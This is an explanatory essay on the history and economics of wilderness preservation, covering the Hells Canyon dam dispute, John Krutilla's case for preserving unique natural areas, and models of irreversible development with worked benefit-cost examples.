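# The economics of wilderness preservation and the origin of irreversibility arguments

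## The Hells Canyon dispute and the case for building the dam

The economics of wilderness preservation is the part of environmental economics that studies what an undeveloped natural place is worth, and when people do better to leave it alone than to dam, mine or log it. It developed in the United States in the late 1960s and early 1970s at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. John Krutilla, an economist there, and several younger colleagues studied a dispute over a hydroelectric dam in Hells Canyon, on the Snake River, and argued that the canyon was worth more wild than dammed. They argued that technology kept making the dam's electricity easier to replace but could not replace the canyon. They also expected the value people placed on unique places to keep rising relative to ordinary goods, and pointed out that the loss would be permanent. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow,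 Anthony Fisher and Claude Henry added a separate reason for caution, which is that an irreversible step is less worthwhile than it seems when better information is on the way. Whether this reasoning also applies to a different kind of irreversible change, the transformation of society by artificial intelligence, depends on which of its premises still hold in that case.

The case for building the dam came first and was a serious one. Through the 1950s, almost everyone with a say in the decision accepted some version of it.

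### A river with three dams on it

The Snake River runs north through Hells Canyon, the deepest canyon in North America, along Idaho's border with Oregon and Washington. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning agency, puts the canyon's length at about 71 miles, its average depth at about a mile, and the drop from the highest bordering peaks at nearly 8,000 feet. Salmon and steelhead trout ran through it in great numbers. These fish are anadromous, meaning they hatch in rivers, grow up at sea and return to spawn. Before the big federal dams, the Snake produced about 40 percent of the adult spring Chinook salmon that returned to the Columbia River system. Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) observed in *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon* that the narrow, steep walls and heavy flow that make the gorge spectacular also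 make it an exceptionally good dam site.

The first fight over the canyon was about who would own the dams. In the late 1940s the two federal dam-building agencies, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, each proposed one very high dam there. Idaho Power, a private utility, came to favour three smaller ones. The federal dam would have stored about 3.88 million acre-feet of water and the company's dams about one million, according to Coffin's engineering thesis, *Analysis of Water Flow Problems in the Hells Canyon Reach* (1977). An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep. Labour unions, farm groups and public utilities supported the federal plan, while chambers of commerce and private utilities supported Idaho Power. Neither camp proposed to leave the river alone. Brooks, in *Public Power, Private Dams* (2006), treats the controversy as a referendum on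 public power more than a quarrel about nature. The 1956 Idaho Senate race supports this reading. Frank Church and other Democrats supported the high federal dam, while their Republican opponents wanted private utilities to develop the gorge (Ewert, *Evolution of an Environmentalist*, 2001).

The Federal Power Commission, which licensed non-federal dams, chose Idaho Power in August 1955. Idaho Power was the only applicant, but the Commission spent a year or more comparing the company's plan with the federal one, according to the appeals court in *National Hells Canyon Association v. Federal Power Commission*. The company finished Brownlee Dam in 1958, Oxbow in 1961 and Hells Canyon Dam in 1967. None of the three has a fish passage. Idaho Power trapped adult salmon and trucked them upstream with some success. Young fish heading for the sea had to cross a warm, slow reservoir to reach a huge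 plastic net meant to collect them, and many swam under or through it. In December 1963 the Commission told the company to abandon the net and build a hatchery.

The next proposals were for the free-flowing stretch of river below these dams. In March 1958 the Pacific Northwest Power Company, a consortium of four private utilities, applied to build High Mountain Sheep, a 670-foot dam about a mile above the point where the Salmon River joins the Snake. Its reservoir would have been 58 miles long. Two years later the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities, proposed an even larger dam, Nez Perce, just below the junction, where it would have blocked fish in the Salmon as well as the Snake. The group later asked for the High Mountain Sheep site as a fallback. In June 1962 Stewart Udall, Secretary of the Interior, suggested that the federal government build a dam there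 itself.

### The arithmetic of a dam

Everyone in this dispute used benefit-cost analysis, which compares a project's total gains with its total losses, both measured in money. For example, a levee that costs $2 million and prevents $3 million of flood damage would pass. Americans had used the method mainly for water projects for a quarter of a century, and the Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee had issued a guide with separate rules for irrigation, flood control, navigation, electric power and recreation.

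Since a dam costs money now and pays it back over decades, the analyst has to put future dollars and present dollars on one scale. Present value is what a stream of future gains is worth today after discounting, and the discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a later gain counts for less than a gain now. For yearly benefits b₁, b₂ and so on over T years, at discount rate i:

PV = b₁/(1 + i) + b₂/(1 + i)² + … + b_T/(1 + i)^T

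At 9 percent, $100 due next year has a present value of about $92. The choice of rate matters far more over the life of a dam than over one year. At 3⅛ percent, $100 due in fifty years is worth about $21 today, but at 9 percent it is worth only $1.34.

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. The opportunity cost of flooding a gorge includes the value of the boating that would have taken place there. Consumer surplus is the amount users would pay for something beyond what they do pay, so a boater who would pay $30 for a day on the river but spends $5 has a surplus of $25. On a wild river with no entrance fee, nearly all the value to visitors is consumer surplus. This value doesn't appear in sales records, whereas a power company can calculate the value of its output from its bills. An analyst who counts only receipts will therefore assign a large value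 to the dam and almost none to the river.

### The supporters' case

The case for the dam drew on a philosophy of conservation developed by Gifford Pinchot (1865–1946), an early head of what became the US Forest Service. For him, conservation meant using natural resources to bring the most benefit to the most people over the long run. He worried about waste and monopoly, and his answer to both was "wise use", the management of forests and rivers so that they keep yielding for as many people as possible. By that standard, a river that flows unused to the sea is a loss to the public. John Muir (1838–1914), the founder of the Sierra Club, by contrast thought wild places valuable in themselves and wrote of them as a way to God.

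Muir and Pinchot had begun as allies. Their decisive fight was over Hetch Hetchy, a valley in Yosemite that San Francisco asked to dam for its water supply in 1906, shortly after fire had devastated the city. Muir likened the plan to turning cathedrals into water tanks. Pinchot conceded that the valley was beautiful but told Congress that the city's need outweighed its beauty, and his side won. Banzhaf (2016), in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, notes that Pinchot had a strong feeling for scenery but regarded it as a private sentiment that had no place in public decisions. Because this excluded love of wilderness from the comparison by definition, the comparison could only favour development.

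The main practical argument for building a dam in Hells Canyon was cheap power. Advocates of the federal high dam promised electricity at prices that would help the whole region's economy grow, with revenue left over to subsidise irrigation for southern Idaho's farmers. Idaho Power replied that its customers' demand was rising and that it could raise the money and start at once. Supporters of High Mountain Sheep made a similar case a decade later. Time reported in *Power One Worth Waiting For* that the dam would cost $257 million and supply 2,000,000 kilowatts to a region whose power needs were growing by 15 percent a year. Kinsey Robinson, chairman of the Pacific Northwest Power Company, called the company's licence "a great victory for multiple-purpose resource development by private capital".

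The High Mountain Sheep dam was also meant to control floods and increase power output downstream. A major flood on the lower Columbia in 1948 had led President Truman to order the federal agencies to plan the basin together. A reservoir could hold back spring water and release it in the dry months, which would reduce flooding and let every dam downstream generate more power from the same river. By 1967 eight federal dams stood between High Mountain Sheep and the ocean, and Congress had authorised a ninth. In *Udall v. Federal Power Commission* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the Corps and the Interior Department considered High Mountain Sheep the last suitable site for a reservoir to regulate the flow to these dams. To the project's supporters, leaving the canyon alone therefore meant losing output at dams the public had already paid for.

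The dam's backers also made arguments about nature. The U.S. Forest Service, in *Hells Canyon Country* (1966), planned for recreation around the future reservoir. The Commission preferred High Mountain Sheep to Nez Perce because it sat above the mouth of the Salmon and would spare that river's fish, so its backers could present it as the conservationist's choice among dams. High Country News, which opposed the dams, wrote in *Dams may still go in Hells Canyon* (1971) that the "prophets of progress" saw an untamed river as "a tragic waste of kilowatts". Though sarcastic, this is a fair statement of wise use.

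### What a kilowatt-hour from a dam is worth

The Commission estimated that power accounted for 85 percent of the benefits of either 1950s plan, so the result of the analysis depended mostly on how one valued electricity. Counting everything households would be willing to pay for electricity greatly overstates the dam's benefits, because without the dam a utility would supply the same electricity from coal, oil or nuclear plants.

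Economists therefore credited a dam only with its saving over the cheapest alternative plant. Krutilla and Cicchetti set out the derivation. Let B_d and C_d stand for the yearly gross benefit and cost of the dam, and B_a and C_a for those of the alternative plant. Building the dam means forgoing the alternative's net benefit, so the net benefit of the dam is

b_d = (B_d − C_d) − (B_a − C_a)

The analyst sizes the alternative to deliver identical service, which makes B_d and B_a equal, and they cancel:

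b_d = C_a − C_d

If a steam plant would cost $20 million a year and the dam would cost $18 million, the dam is worth $2 million a year, regardless of how much people value the electricity.

The rule is sound, and it restrained promoters. But it also makes the dam's worth a small difference between two large numbers. If the cost of the steam plant fell by only 5 percent, from $20 million to $19 million, the dam would lose half its benefit. Krutilla later based much of his argument on that sensitivity. The rule also holds only if someone would otherwise build the alternative plant. If the region does not yet need the power, the dam saves no such expense.

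Federal agencies applied the rule loosely. Carlin (1967), in *The Grand Canyon Controversy, or, How Reclamation Justifies the Unjustifiable*, objected that they did not have to choose the least-cost alternative, and that they charged their own projects 3⅛ percent interest while charging the alternative the rate its builders would probably pay. Since most of a dam's cost falls at the start, a low interest rate makes it look more economical. Interest alone on $257 million comes to about $8 million a year at 3⅛ percent and about $23 million at 9 percent. The Commission had faced the same problem in 1955, when supporters of the high dam compared it at federal interest rates with Idaho Power's dams at private rates. The commissioners called the comparison of little value and insisted on the same financing for both. Carlin's objection therefore applies more to a federal High Mountain Sheep dam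 than to the private one.

### Krutilla and Eckstein's comparison

Krutilla first studied the canyon as a conventional analyst of water projects. In 1958 he and Otto Eckstein published *Multiple Purpose River Development*, which Banzhaf places at the frontier of benefit-cost analysis for its time. They chose the canyon for their chapter on the Snake, *Hells Canyon Case*, because it was an easy subject for the method. Most of what the projects would supply could be sold, and ordinary techniques could value the rest.

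They compared the Corps's single high dam with Idaho Power's three smaller ones on power, flood control and navigation. They found the federal plan more efficient than the company's, and a hypothetical two-dam plan more efficient than either. Three years earlier, the Commission had found that the company's plan had the higher ratio of benefits to costs on power. Benefit-cost analysis therefore did not settle the matter by itself, even among people who agreed on what to count.

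All three options involved damming the canyon. Krutilla and Eckstein did mention preserving wilderness for its "aesthetic appeal", but they classed it as a value "in addition to economic efficiency", which politicians could weigh once the economists had finished. This was Pinchot's division of labour, stated more technically, and it was also orthodox economics. Many economists still defined their subject as the study of material wealth. The rival definition, under which any choice that involves giving something up is an economic choice, was only then becoming dominant. Under the older definition, economists did not count the value of a canyon that nobody sold. Krutilla later acknowledged the omission with some regret.

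### The licence and the Supreme Court

The licensing of High Mountain Sheep took six years. The hearings went ahead even though the Department of the Interior had advised the Commission in November 1960, before Udall took office, that the region could do without either dam for some years (*Interior Recommends Against Immediate Power License on Middle Snake*, 1960). The department said that a treaty with Canada would allow other large power projects on the Columbia, and that biologists could use the delay to work on the fish problem.

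The Commission granted Pacific Northwest Power the licence on 5 February 1964 and amended its order on 30 April, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Washington Public Power Supply System v. Federal Power Commission* (1966). Banzhaf dates the Commission's ruling to 1962, but that year's decision was a recommendation in the company's favour, made on 8 October by the Commission's examiner, the official who hears the evidence and proposes a decision. The commissioners unanimously opposed a federal dam but split three to two on whether the company's earlier permit for the same reach of the river gave it priority over the public utilities.

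The appeals court upheld the licence in March 1966, but the Supreme Court overturned it on 5 June 1967 by six votes to two, in an opinion by Justice William O. Douglas. The Interior Department sued partly to protect salmon, which is the motive the Northwest Power and Conservation Council gives, but Udall's main legal claim was that the Commission had never properly considered having the federal government build the dam. By the time he reached the Supreme Court, he was ready to ask Congress for a federal dam at once, though the case ended up stopping High Mountain Sheep.

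Douglas accepted Udall's claim and then took up the broader "question whether any dam should be constructed". He wrote that the Commission and its examiner had assumed that somebody must build the project now. Neither had found that waiting, or never building, would be worse for the public. The company's ability to use the power and the region's need for it were relevant but did not decide the matter. The test was the public interest, which required the Commission to examine future demand and supply, other sources of power, the case for keeping stretches of wild river, and the protection of fish and wildlife.

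The Court could quote the Commission's own admission that real damage to the fish runs was probable whatever the licensee did. Udall had listed newly approved dams and a 905,000-kilowatt thermal plant at Hanford in Washington State as other sources of power. He estimated that the region would not need High Mountain Sheep before 1972–73, while the Commission's date was 1970–71. That difference alone would have justified a short postponement at most. Douglas looked further ahead because the licence would run for fifty years. He cited forecasts that nuclear energy would meet about a third of total energy needs by the end of the century and most of them by the middle of the next, as well as a million-kilowatt nuclear plant that utilities planned for the Columbia basin by 1975. He reasoned that if the alternatives were improving that fast, harm to fish and wildlife might be "all-important".

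Justice Harlan, joined by Justice Stewart, dissented sharply. Congress had given this judgment to the Commission, which had 14,327 pages of testimony and exhibits before it. Harlan thought the majority had substituted its own preferences, and its own findings on salmon and nuclear power, for the agency's. He added that no party had suggested that the site might need no dam, and that the Court had raised the idea itself. The majority took no position on whether anyone should build a dam and only ordered the Commission to examine the question. But that order made preservation a possible outcome of a licensing hearing, and it gave the Commission a reason to hear evidence on what an undammed canyon was worth.

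### The second hearing and the 1975 Act

When the case went back to the Commission, the two power groups stopped competing and filed a joint application. The Interior Department tried to join them in late 1968 but withdrew under the new Nixon administration. Nixon's Interior Secretary, Walter Hickel, proposed a moratorium on dams. Krutilla testified in 1969 as an expert "Friend of the Commission". He had previously treated the scenery as outside economics, but he now counted the loss of the wild canyon as an opportunity cost of the dam and concluded that the figures favoured preservation.

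The examiner again recommended a licence, this time for a pair of dams at Pleasant Valley and Mountain Sheep, on the condition that construction not begin before 12 September 1975. According to Coffin, the delay was meant to allow time to study whether this part of the Snake belonged in the National Wild and Scenic Rivers System, the federal list of protected rivers. The recommendation therefore went against Krutilla on the main question, and the delay was not based on benefit-cost analysis. The Commission was still working on the case in February 1975, when it released a draft environmental impact statement.

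Congress ended the matter first. Church and his Idaho colleague Len Jordan introduced a moratorium bill in 1968, which passed the Senate in 1970 but failed in the House. Senator Bob Packwood of Oregon proposed permanent protection in 1970, and several more bills failed before one succeeded at the end of 1975. That Act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-199* (1975), created the Hells Canyon National Recreation Area, barred the Commission from licensing any new dam inside it, and cancelled the Asotin Dam, a federal project downstream that Congress had authorised in 1962. It left Idaho Power's three dams in operation and protected the water rights of upstream users.

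The available sources do not show that the economic testimony influenced this result. The Act's stated purposes are to preserve the canyon's natural beauty and its historical and archaeological values for present and future generations, and to enhance its recreational and ecological values. Senator Jim McClure's office, in *Hells Canyon National Recreation Area becomes law* (1976), praised the law for protecting Idaho's water and for keeping a unique piece of America from being "developed and spoiled". Fifty years later, *A fifty-year anniversary by the unlikely victors who saved Hells Canyon*, in 1859 Oregon's Magazine, credited conservation campaigners and Packwood. Coffin, who followed the hearings and the bills closely and wrote within two years of the Act, does not mention the economists. Banzhaf discusses them at length and credits Krutilla with changing the economics of natural resources,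 but does not claim that he changed the examiner's mind or a vote in Congress.

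## Krutilla's case for preserving unique natural areas

In the mid-1960s, Krutilla changed his mind about what counts as economic. He was an outdoorsman who read Muir, and around this time he and his wife Shirley began taking courses in ecology, geology and soil science, according to Banzhaf. He set out his new view in *Conservation Reconsidered*, a ten-page article published in September 1967, three months after the Supreme Court sent the High Mountain Sheep licence back to the Commission. Krutilla argued that economists had worried about the wrong kind of scarcity. He said they feared running out of raw materials, which technology was good at replacing, and ignored the loss of landscapes, which it could not replace.

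### From raw materials to landscapes

The fear of running short of raw materials went back at least to Thomas Malthus, who warned around 1800 that population would outrun the food supply. Heavy use of minerals and fuel in the two world wars revived it. In *Population Change and Resources*, Harold Barnett described a general belief that resources were scarce relative to population and that this scarcity made growth harder. Economists therefore saw conservation as deciding how fast to use up a stock of coal, oil or timber, and how much to leave for later generations.

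Barnett, a colleague of Krutilla's at Resources for the Future, tested the belief with Chandler Morse in *Scarcity and Growth* (1963). They found that the cost of producing food and raw materials had not risen over time. As the best deposits ran down, industry learned to work poorer ones or switched to other materials, and Barnett and Morse thought that this progress sustained itself. At the end, though, they wrote that some things might prove harder to replace, including "the intangible satisfactions derived from the appearance of the environment". They asked for a way to weigh such satisfactions against material wealth.

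Three of Krutilla's younger colleagues later recalled that the book affected him deeply. He accepted its main finding and drew a conclusion from it that was not in the book. If technology can replace any particular source of copper or energy, there is less reason to hoard those materials for the future, but also less reason to flood or dig up any particular place to get them. Krutilla wrote that the old concern with husbanding resource stocks "may now be outmoded by advances in technology", and that the central problem had become how to provide people, now and later, with "the amenities associated with unspoiled natural environments".

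In numbered form, his argument runs as follows:

1. Technology keeps lowering the cost of the goods that developed land yields, but it cannot make another canyon or bring back an extinct species.
2. Demand for unique natural places grows while their supply does not, so their value rises relative to that of produced goods.
3. Development destroys such a place for good, whereas people can still develop a preserved place later.
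4. What people would pay to keep the place, whether or not they visit it, is part of their real income, so its loss is a cost of development.
5. Nobody can collect most of that payment, so markets give landowners too little reason to preserve.

Markets therefore preserve less than they should, the right amount to preserve is probably growing, and benefit-cost studies that omit these costs are biased towards development.

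The first three premises concern change over time, and the last two concern what to count. Economists before Krutilla had mostly got the fourth wrong, as he had himself in 1958.

### Why technology favours the canyon

The first premise is the least obvious, because a growing economy seems to need more dams. Krutilla and Cicchetti explained it by pointing out that a household gets the same use from a kilowatt-hour of electricity whether it comes from falling water, coal or a nuclear reaction. Electricity itself is hard to replace, since a kerosene lamp is a poor substitute for an electric light, but nobody has to give up electric light because a particular dam isn't built. Hydropower is an intermediate good, meaning one used to produce something else, and such goods usually have close substitutes.

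A wild canyon provides its services directly to the people who enjoy it. No factory can produce more of it, and few other places can replace it for people who value the features that make it rare. When demand for power rises, engineers can build better power plants, but rising demand for the canyon only makes it scarcer. This is asymmetric technical progress, which lowers the cost of produced goods but cannot increase the supply of natural places.

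The argument against the dam depends on whether the site's services have substitutes. A defender of the dam could point out that the site, too, is a gift of nature that engineers cannot manufacture, but other plants can supply its power. This objection has more force for the dam's other purpose, regulating the river for the dams downstream, because a steam plant cannot hold back a spring flood.

The asymmetry matters because of the way it interacts with discounting. Suppose that the canyon's yearly benefit starts at b₀ and grows at rate a, while the dam's starts at d₀ and shrinks at rate r as competing plants improve. With discount rate i, the benefits in year t have these present values:

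canyon: b₀ × (1 + a)ᵗ / (1 + i)ᵗ

dam: d₀ / [(1 + i)ᵗ × (1 + r)ᵗ]

Growth in the canyon's benefits offsets part of their discounting, while technical progress acts as a second discount rate on the dam's benefits. At a discount rate of 9 percent, if the canyon's benefit is $100 a year now and grows at 5 percent a year, its benefit in year fifty has a present value of $15.42, compared with $1.34 without growth. If the dam's benefit is also $100 now but shrinks at 4 percent a year, its benefit in year fifty has a present value of 19 cents. The two benefits are equal today, but in year fifty the canyon's is worth about eighty times the dam's. A conventional study, which fixed the dam's benefit at its value on the construction date, would have treated them as equal throughout.

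### Why relative value should rise

To justify the growth rate *a*, Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, divided it into two parts. Population growth increases the number of people who want to use the canyon at any given price, and income growth increases what each of them would pay. If the number of people grows at 3 percent a year and the amount each would pay grows at 2 percent, total benefits grow at about 5 percent. Rising education also seemed to increase people's taste for spending their leisure in natural places. The number of visitors cannot grow forever, because beyond some point they crowd one another or damage the canyon.

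Fisher and his co-authors then gave three conditions which together guarantee that the price part rises, meaning that the value of a fixed natural service increases relative to the price of produced goods as incomes grow:

- Produced goods include no good substitute for the service.
- Demand for the service has higher income and initial price elasticities than demand for produced goods in general. The income elasticity is the percentage by which demand rises when income rises by 1 percent, and the price elasticity is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1 percent.
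- People spend a smaller share of their budgets on the service than on produced goods in general.

The condition on price elasticity is odd because people usually respond weakly to the price of something that has no good substitute. If demand does respond strongly, a small price rise brings it back to the fixed supply, which slows the increase in value. Fisher and his co-authors did not print the derivation but offered to send it on request.

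V. Kerry Smith, an economist who also worked with Krutilla, found that the argument does not need the conditions on price elasticity and budget share. His model in *Relative Prices, Technical Change, and Environmental Preservation* (Smith 1975) has three goods: natural amenities, manufactured goods, and a third good that could substitute for either. The relative price of amenities rose at a rate that depended on how fast demand for amenities grew with income compared with demand for manufactures, how close the substitutes were, and how easily the economy could shift resources from producing one good to producing the other. Shifting resources into producing canyons is close to impossible. Smith quoted Krutilla's remark that technology was unlikely ever to replicate "the grand geomorphologic wonders".

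Economists now usually put the idea in a single formula. Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2023), in *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay*, derive it from a standard description of preferences. Let C be the consumption of produced goods and E the supply of natural ones. People's wellbeing is

U = [αC^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here α is the weight people give to produced goods, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one good replaces another. A value below 1 means that they replace each other poorly. The relative value p of the natural good is the amount of produced goods that people would give up for one more unit of it. It equals the extra wellbeing from a unit of E divided by the extra wellbeing from a unit of C, which works out as

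p = [(1 − α)/α] × (C/E)^(1/σ)

So p depends on how plentiful produced goods are relative to natural ones. If C grows at rate g_C and E at rate g_E, then

growth rate of p = (g_C − g_E)/σ

Suppose that consumption grows at 2 percent a year and the supply of wild canyons is fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, a canyon's value relative to produced goods rises at 2/0.5 = 4 percent a year, reaching about seven times its starting level after fifty years. With an elasticity of 2, it rises at 1 percent a year, reaching about 1.6 times its starting level over the same period. If the supply of wild canyons also shrinks by 1 percent a year, the two rates become 6 percent and 1.5 percent.

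In the formula, relative value rises even when produced goods are fairly good substitutes. It stays constant only if the two kinds of goods substitute perfectly or grow at the same rate. Whether canyons also become a larger part of the economy depends on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, the total value of a fixed set of canyons grows 2 percentage points a year faster than consumption. With an elasticity of 2, it grows 1 point slower, so each canyon becomes more valuable but canyons as a whole become a smaller part of the economy. Krutilla believed that preserving wild places was becoming the central problem of conservation, which fits the first case much better than the second.

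Drupp, Hänsel and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for the increasing benefits from scarce ecosystems*, explain the mechanism in terms Krutilla would have recognised. As people grow richer, they want more television shows and more trips to national parks. Studios make more shows, but the supply of parks does not increase. The article replaces 1/σ with the income elasticity of willingness to pay, the percentage by which willingness to pay for nature rises when income rises by 1 percent. The two are equal under the preferences described above, and economists can estimate the income elasticity from surveys. With an elasticity of 1, income growth of 2 percent and a discount rate of 2 percent, accounting for rising willingness to pay over a century increases the present value of an unchanging ecosystem's services by 131 percent.

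An analyst can get the same result by keeping the canyon's yearly value fixed and discounting it at a lower rate. If the canyon's relative value rises at 4 percent a year and the discount rate for produced goods is 9 percent, the rate for the canyon is about 5 percent. The lower rate only accounts for the rise in relative value and does not give nature special treatment.

The formula applies to natural goods as a group, but Hells Canyon is a single place. Krutilla and Cicchetti assumed that no similar canyon could absorb its visitors. If other canyons would serve them nearly as well, flooding this one costs less today. That cost still rises over time because the supply of other canyons is also fixed. Similar canyons therefore weaken the case for preservation mainly by lowering the starting value b₀, and affect the growth rate much less.

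### Values that owners cannot collect

The value to visitors is only part of what Krutilla wanted to count. Some people would feel the loss of a canyon that they never intended to see. He had in mind "the spiritual descendants of John Muir", such as members of the Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society, to whom the loss of a species or the scarring of a landscape caused "acute distress". For them, he wrote, the survival of a scenic wonder is "a significant part of the real income of many individuals". Real income here means everything that makes people better off, including things for which they do not pay. Economists later named this existence value, which is what people would pay to know that something exists, even if they never use it. By the 1980s some of them were using it to calculate damages against companies, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market research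 group, in *How Much Is God Worth?*

Krutilla took a related idea, option value, from the economist Burton Weisbrod, who had published it in 1964. Option value is what people who may want a good later would pay now to keep it available. Someone who has never been to Hells Canyon but might take up rafting after retirement could reasonably pay a few dollars a year to make sure the river will still be there, as people pay for insurance. The payment makes sense only because the canyon could not be rebuilt once lost. Krutilla and Cicchetti listed option value among the canyon's benefits but left it out of their calculations. Quasi-option value, which Arrow, Fisher and Henry introduced in 1974, has a similar name but concerns the use of information that arrives later.

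Markets undersupply wilderness that people value for its existence or for the chance to visit later. Suppose that a million households would each pay $2 a year to know that a canyon is still wild. Together they value it at $2 million a year, but a private owner has no way to collect the money. Households that refuse to pay benefit anyway, so each can leave the payment to others, which economists call free-riding. Similarly, an owner who sells rafting tickets earns nothing from people who might come later but have not yet done so. A power company, by contrast, can disconnect customers who don't pay, so a private owner deciding between a dam and a wild river will lean towards the dam.

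Krutilla (1967) argued in a short article for *Resources*, his institute's magazine, that public ownership does not automatically solve this. A public agency choosing between a reservoir for many water-skiers and rapids for a few canoeists tends to follow the majority. Each decision may look fair by itself, but if agencies decide one river at a time and always side with the majority, the canoeists end up with no rivers. Private markets often serve minority tastes better, since custom shops survive by serving a few people who care a great deal. Krutilla wanted agencies to plan whole systems of rivers and landscapes, and to provide for each taste according to how many people held it and how strongly. This argument does not depend on forecasts of technology or incomes.

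### Which conclusions need which premises

Krutilla's criticism of benefit-cost studies also does not depend on the first three premises. If a wild canyon is worth $3 million a year to people and a dam would save $2 million, the dam is a bad investment, even if technology never changes and engineers could remove the dam at any time. The analyst only has to count the canyon's value, as the fourth premise requires. The fifth premise explains why private owners will not count it themselves.

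The first three premises matter when the dam is worth more than the canyon today. Fisher and colleagues modelled this case with a planner who divides a fixed area of land between preservation and development and can never reverse development. They found that the planner should sometimes refuse a project whose current benefits exceed its current costs, because the planner would soon want to undo it.

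Suppose that a dam is worth $1 million a year more than the canyon for ten years, and that the canyon is worth $1 million a year more than the dam every year after that. If removing the dam cost nothing and restored the canyon, the best plan would be to build it and remove it after ten years. If the dam is permanent, the planner must count the later loss against the early gain, but irreversibility does not determine how large that loss is. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the gain has a present value of $7.7 million and the loss $12.3 million, so the planner should leave the canyon alone. At 9 percent, the gain is $6.4 million and the loss $4.7 million, so the planner should build the dam.

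This kind of refusal requires irreversibility and some reason to expect the comparison to shift in the canyon's favor. Either trend could be reason enough, since rising incomes could make the canyon worth more each year and falling power costs could erode the dam's advantage. Both trends are necessary only when the canyon's initial value is far below the dam's. In the fifty-year example above, the canyon's value grows by a factor of about eleven and the dam's falls by a factor of about seven, which together produce the factor of eighty.

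The first two premises are also less independent than they look. In the formula, relative value rises because produced goods become more plentiful and natural ones do not. If technology could make convincing canyons as cheaply as televisions, the two growth rates would be equal and relative value would stop rising. Both premises therefore rely on the claim that nobody can make a canyon, and anyone who rejects it loses half of the first premise and most of the second.

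Irreversibility alone is a weak argument for preserving a place. A gravel pit also permanently changes the land, and no one thinks that is enough to forbid it. The place must already be valuable, because a value that starts near zero stays small for a long time even as it grows.

Krutilla's third premise is also in tension with the other two. He pointed out that a society that preserves a canyon can always build the dam later. But that freedom has value only if forecasts of the dam's and the canyon's benefits might be wrong. If the dam's benefits are certain to fall and the canyon's are certain to rise, nobody will ever want to use it. Fisher and his co-authors concluded that, under these trends, a planner should build the Hells Canyon project immediately or not at all.

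### Leopold's objection

Aldo Leopold (1887–1948) objected to this way of defending nature before Krutilla attempted it. Leopold trained as a forester at Yale, worked in Pinchot's Forest Service, and later held a post in a department of agricultural economics at the University of Wisconsin. Early in his career, though, he reasoned much as an economist would. He compared wilderness to six vacant lots where neighbourhood children play ball. He said that building houses on the first five might count as development, but building on the sixth would be stupidity.

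Leopold later lost faith in such arguments. In *A Sand County Almanac* (1949) he wrote that most wild species have no economic value. Wisconsin had 22,000 native species of higher plants and animals, and he doubted that people could sell, eat or otherwise make economic use of more than 5 percent of them. When a species without economic value is in danger and people love it, he wrote, "we invent subterfuges to give it economic importance". His example was songbirds. When they seemed to be disappearing at the start of the century, ornithologists produced shaky evidence that insects would overrun humanity without them. Leopold thought that the birds were entitled to continue existing whether or not they had economic value. He wanted a new ethic for people's relations with the land that did not depend on economic motives.

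Krutilla greatly admired Leopold, but he thought economics could account for people's love of nature, which Leopold said it could not. As Banzhaf reconstructs his answer, if people love a songbird, that love is already an economic value, so nobody has to invent a claim about insect control. This is a good answer to the charge of subterfuge, because conservationists who appeal to existence value state their real motive openly, and their argument does not depend on whether the birds are needed to control insects.

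Krutilla's argument does not address Leopold's other claim, that species had a right to exist whatever people felt about them. Muir had similarly said that rattlesnakes were "good for themselves". Existence value depends entirely on human preferences, so a plant that nobody has heard of has none, and a well-known place would lose its existence value if people stopped caring about it. Because economists measure this value by what people would pay, it also gives more weight to those who have more money. Krutilla included love of wilderness in the comparison from which Pinchot had excluded it, but the benefits of a large enough dam could still outweigh it.

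## The Hells Canyon calculation

Krutilla's premises imply which way the values of a dam and a canyon will move, but not how far. By conventional methods, the High Mountain Sheep dam had a net benefit of $2.9 million a year, far more than the value of the fishing and hunting it would spoil, which was about $0.9 million a year. To overturn this result, Krutilla and his colleagues had to estimate a rate for each trend and add up the benefits over many decades. He first did this in exhibits for the Federal Power Commission, and the method became public in two articles in 1972. Krutilla and Cicchetti concentrated on the numbers, while Fisher and colleagues added a general model of when to develop wild land.

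### Developing land that cannot be restored

In the model, a planner controls a fixed area of land, L, such as a river and its canyon. At time t, P units of it are wild and D units are developed. Wild land yields a yearly benefit B_P and developed land a yearly benefit B_D, both with diminishing returns. I is the money spent that year on converting wild land. The planner wants the largest possible total of discounted net benefits:

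total = ∫ e^(−it) [B_P(P, t) + B_D(D, t) − I(t)] dt

The integral sums over all future time, and e^(−it) discounts continuously at rate i instead of once a year. The unusual term is B_P, which benefit-cost studies of dams generally left out, in effect setting it to zero.

The planner works under three rules. Wild land P and developed land D add up to the total L, so P + D = L. Developing one more unit costs c, so spending I adds I/c units to D. Finally, I cannot be negative, so D can never fall. This last rule makes development irreversible, and the authors thought that much of the conflict between preservation and development would vanish without it.

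Suppose for a moment that the planner could undo development and get the money back. Each year would then stand alone, as if the planner were renting the land. The planner would develop up to the point where the last unit's yearly benefit just covered the interest on its cost plus the benefit of leaving it wild:

marginal B_D = i × c + marginal B_P

If converting a mile of river costs $1 million, the discount rate is 9 percent and the wild mile yields $30,000 a year, the developed mile has to yield at least $120,000 a year to justify the conversion. The amount of land that passes this test rises and falls as demand and technology change. Fisher and his co-authors called the resulting path myopic because a planner who follows it looks only at the present year.

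When development is permanent, the planner cannot follow that path downward. The best plan follows it up for a while, stops before the peak, and then holds development steady until the short-sighted path has dropped below that level and climbed back to it. Development is too low early in the pause and too high later. The best level to stop at is the one where these two errors cancel out after discounting.

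For example, suppose developing one more mile would bring a net gain of $1,000 a year for ten years, then a net loss for ten years, and would break even after that. At a discount rate of 9 percent, a loss of about $2,370 a year in the second decade cancels the gains of the first. If the planner expects a larger loss, the mile should stay undeveloped.

### "Immediately, if at all"

In Hells Canyon, the authors expected the dam's benefits to fall over time and the benefits of preserving the canyon to rise, so the short-sighted path of development only declines. The pause in development is therefore permanent, and the only question is whether to build anything before it starts.

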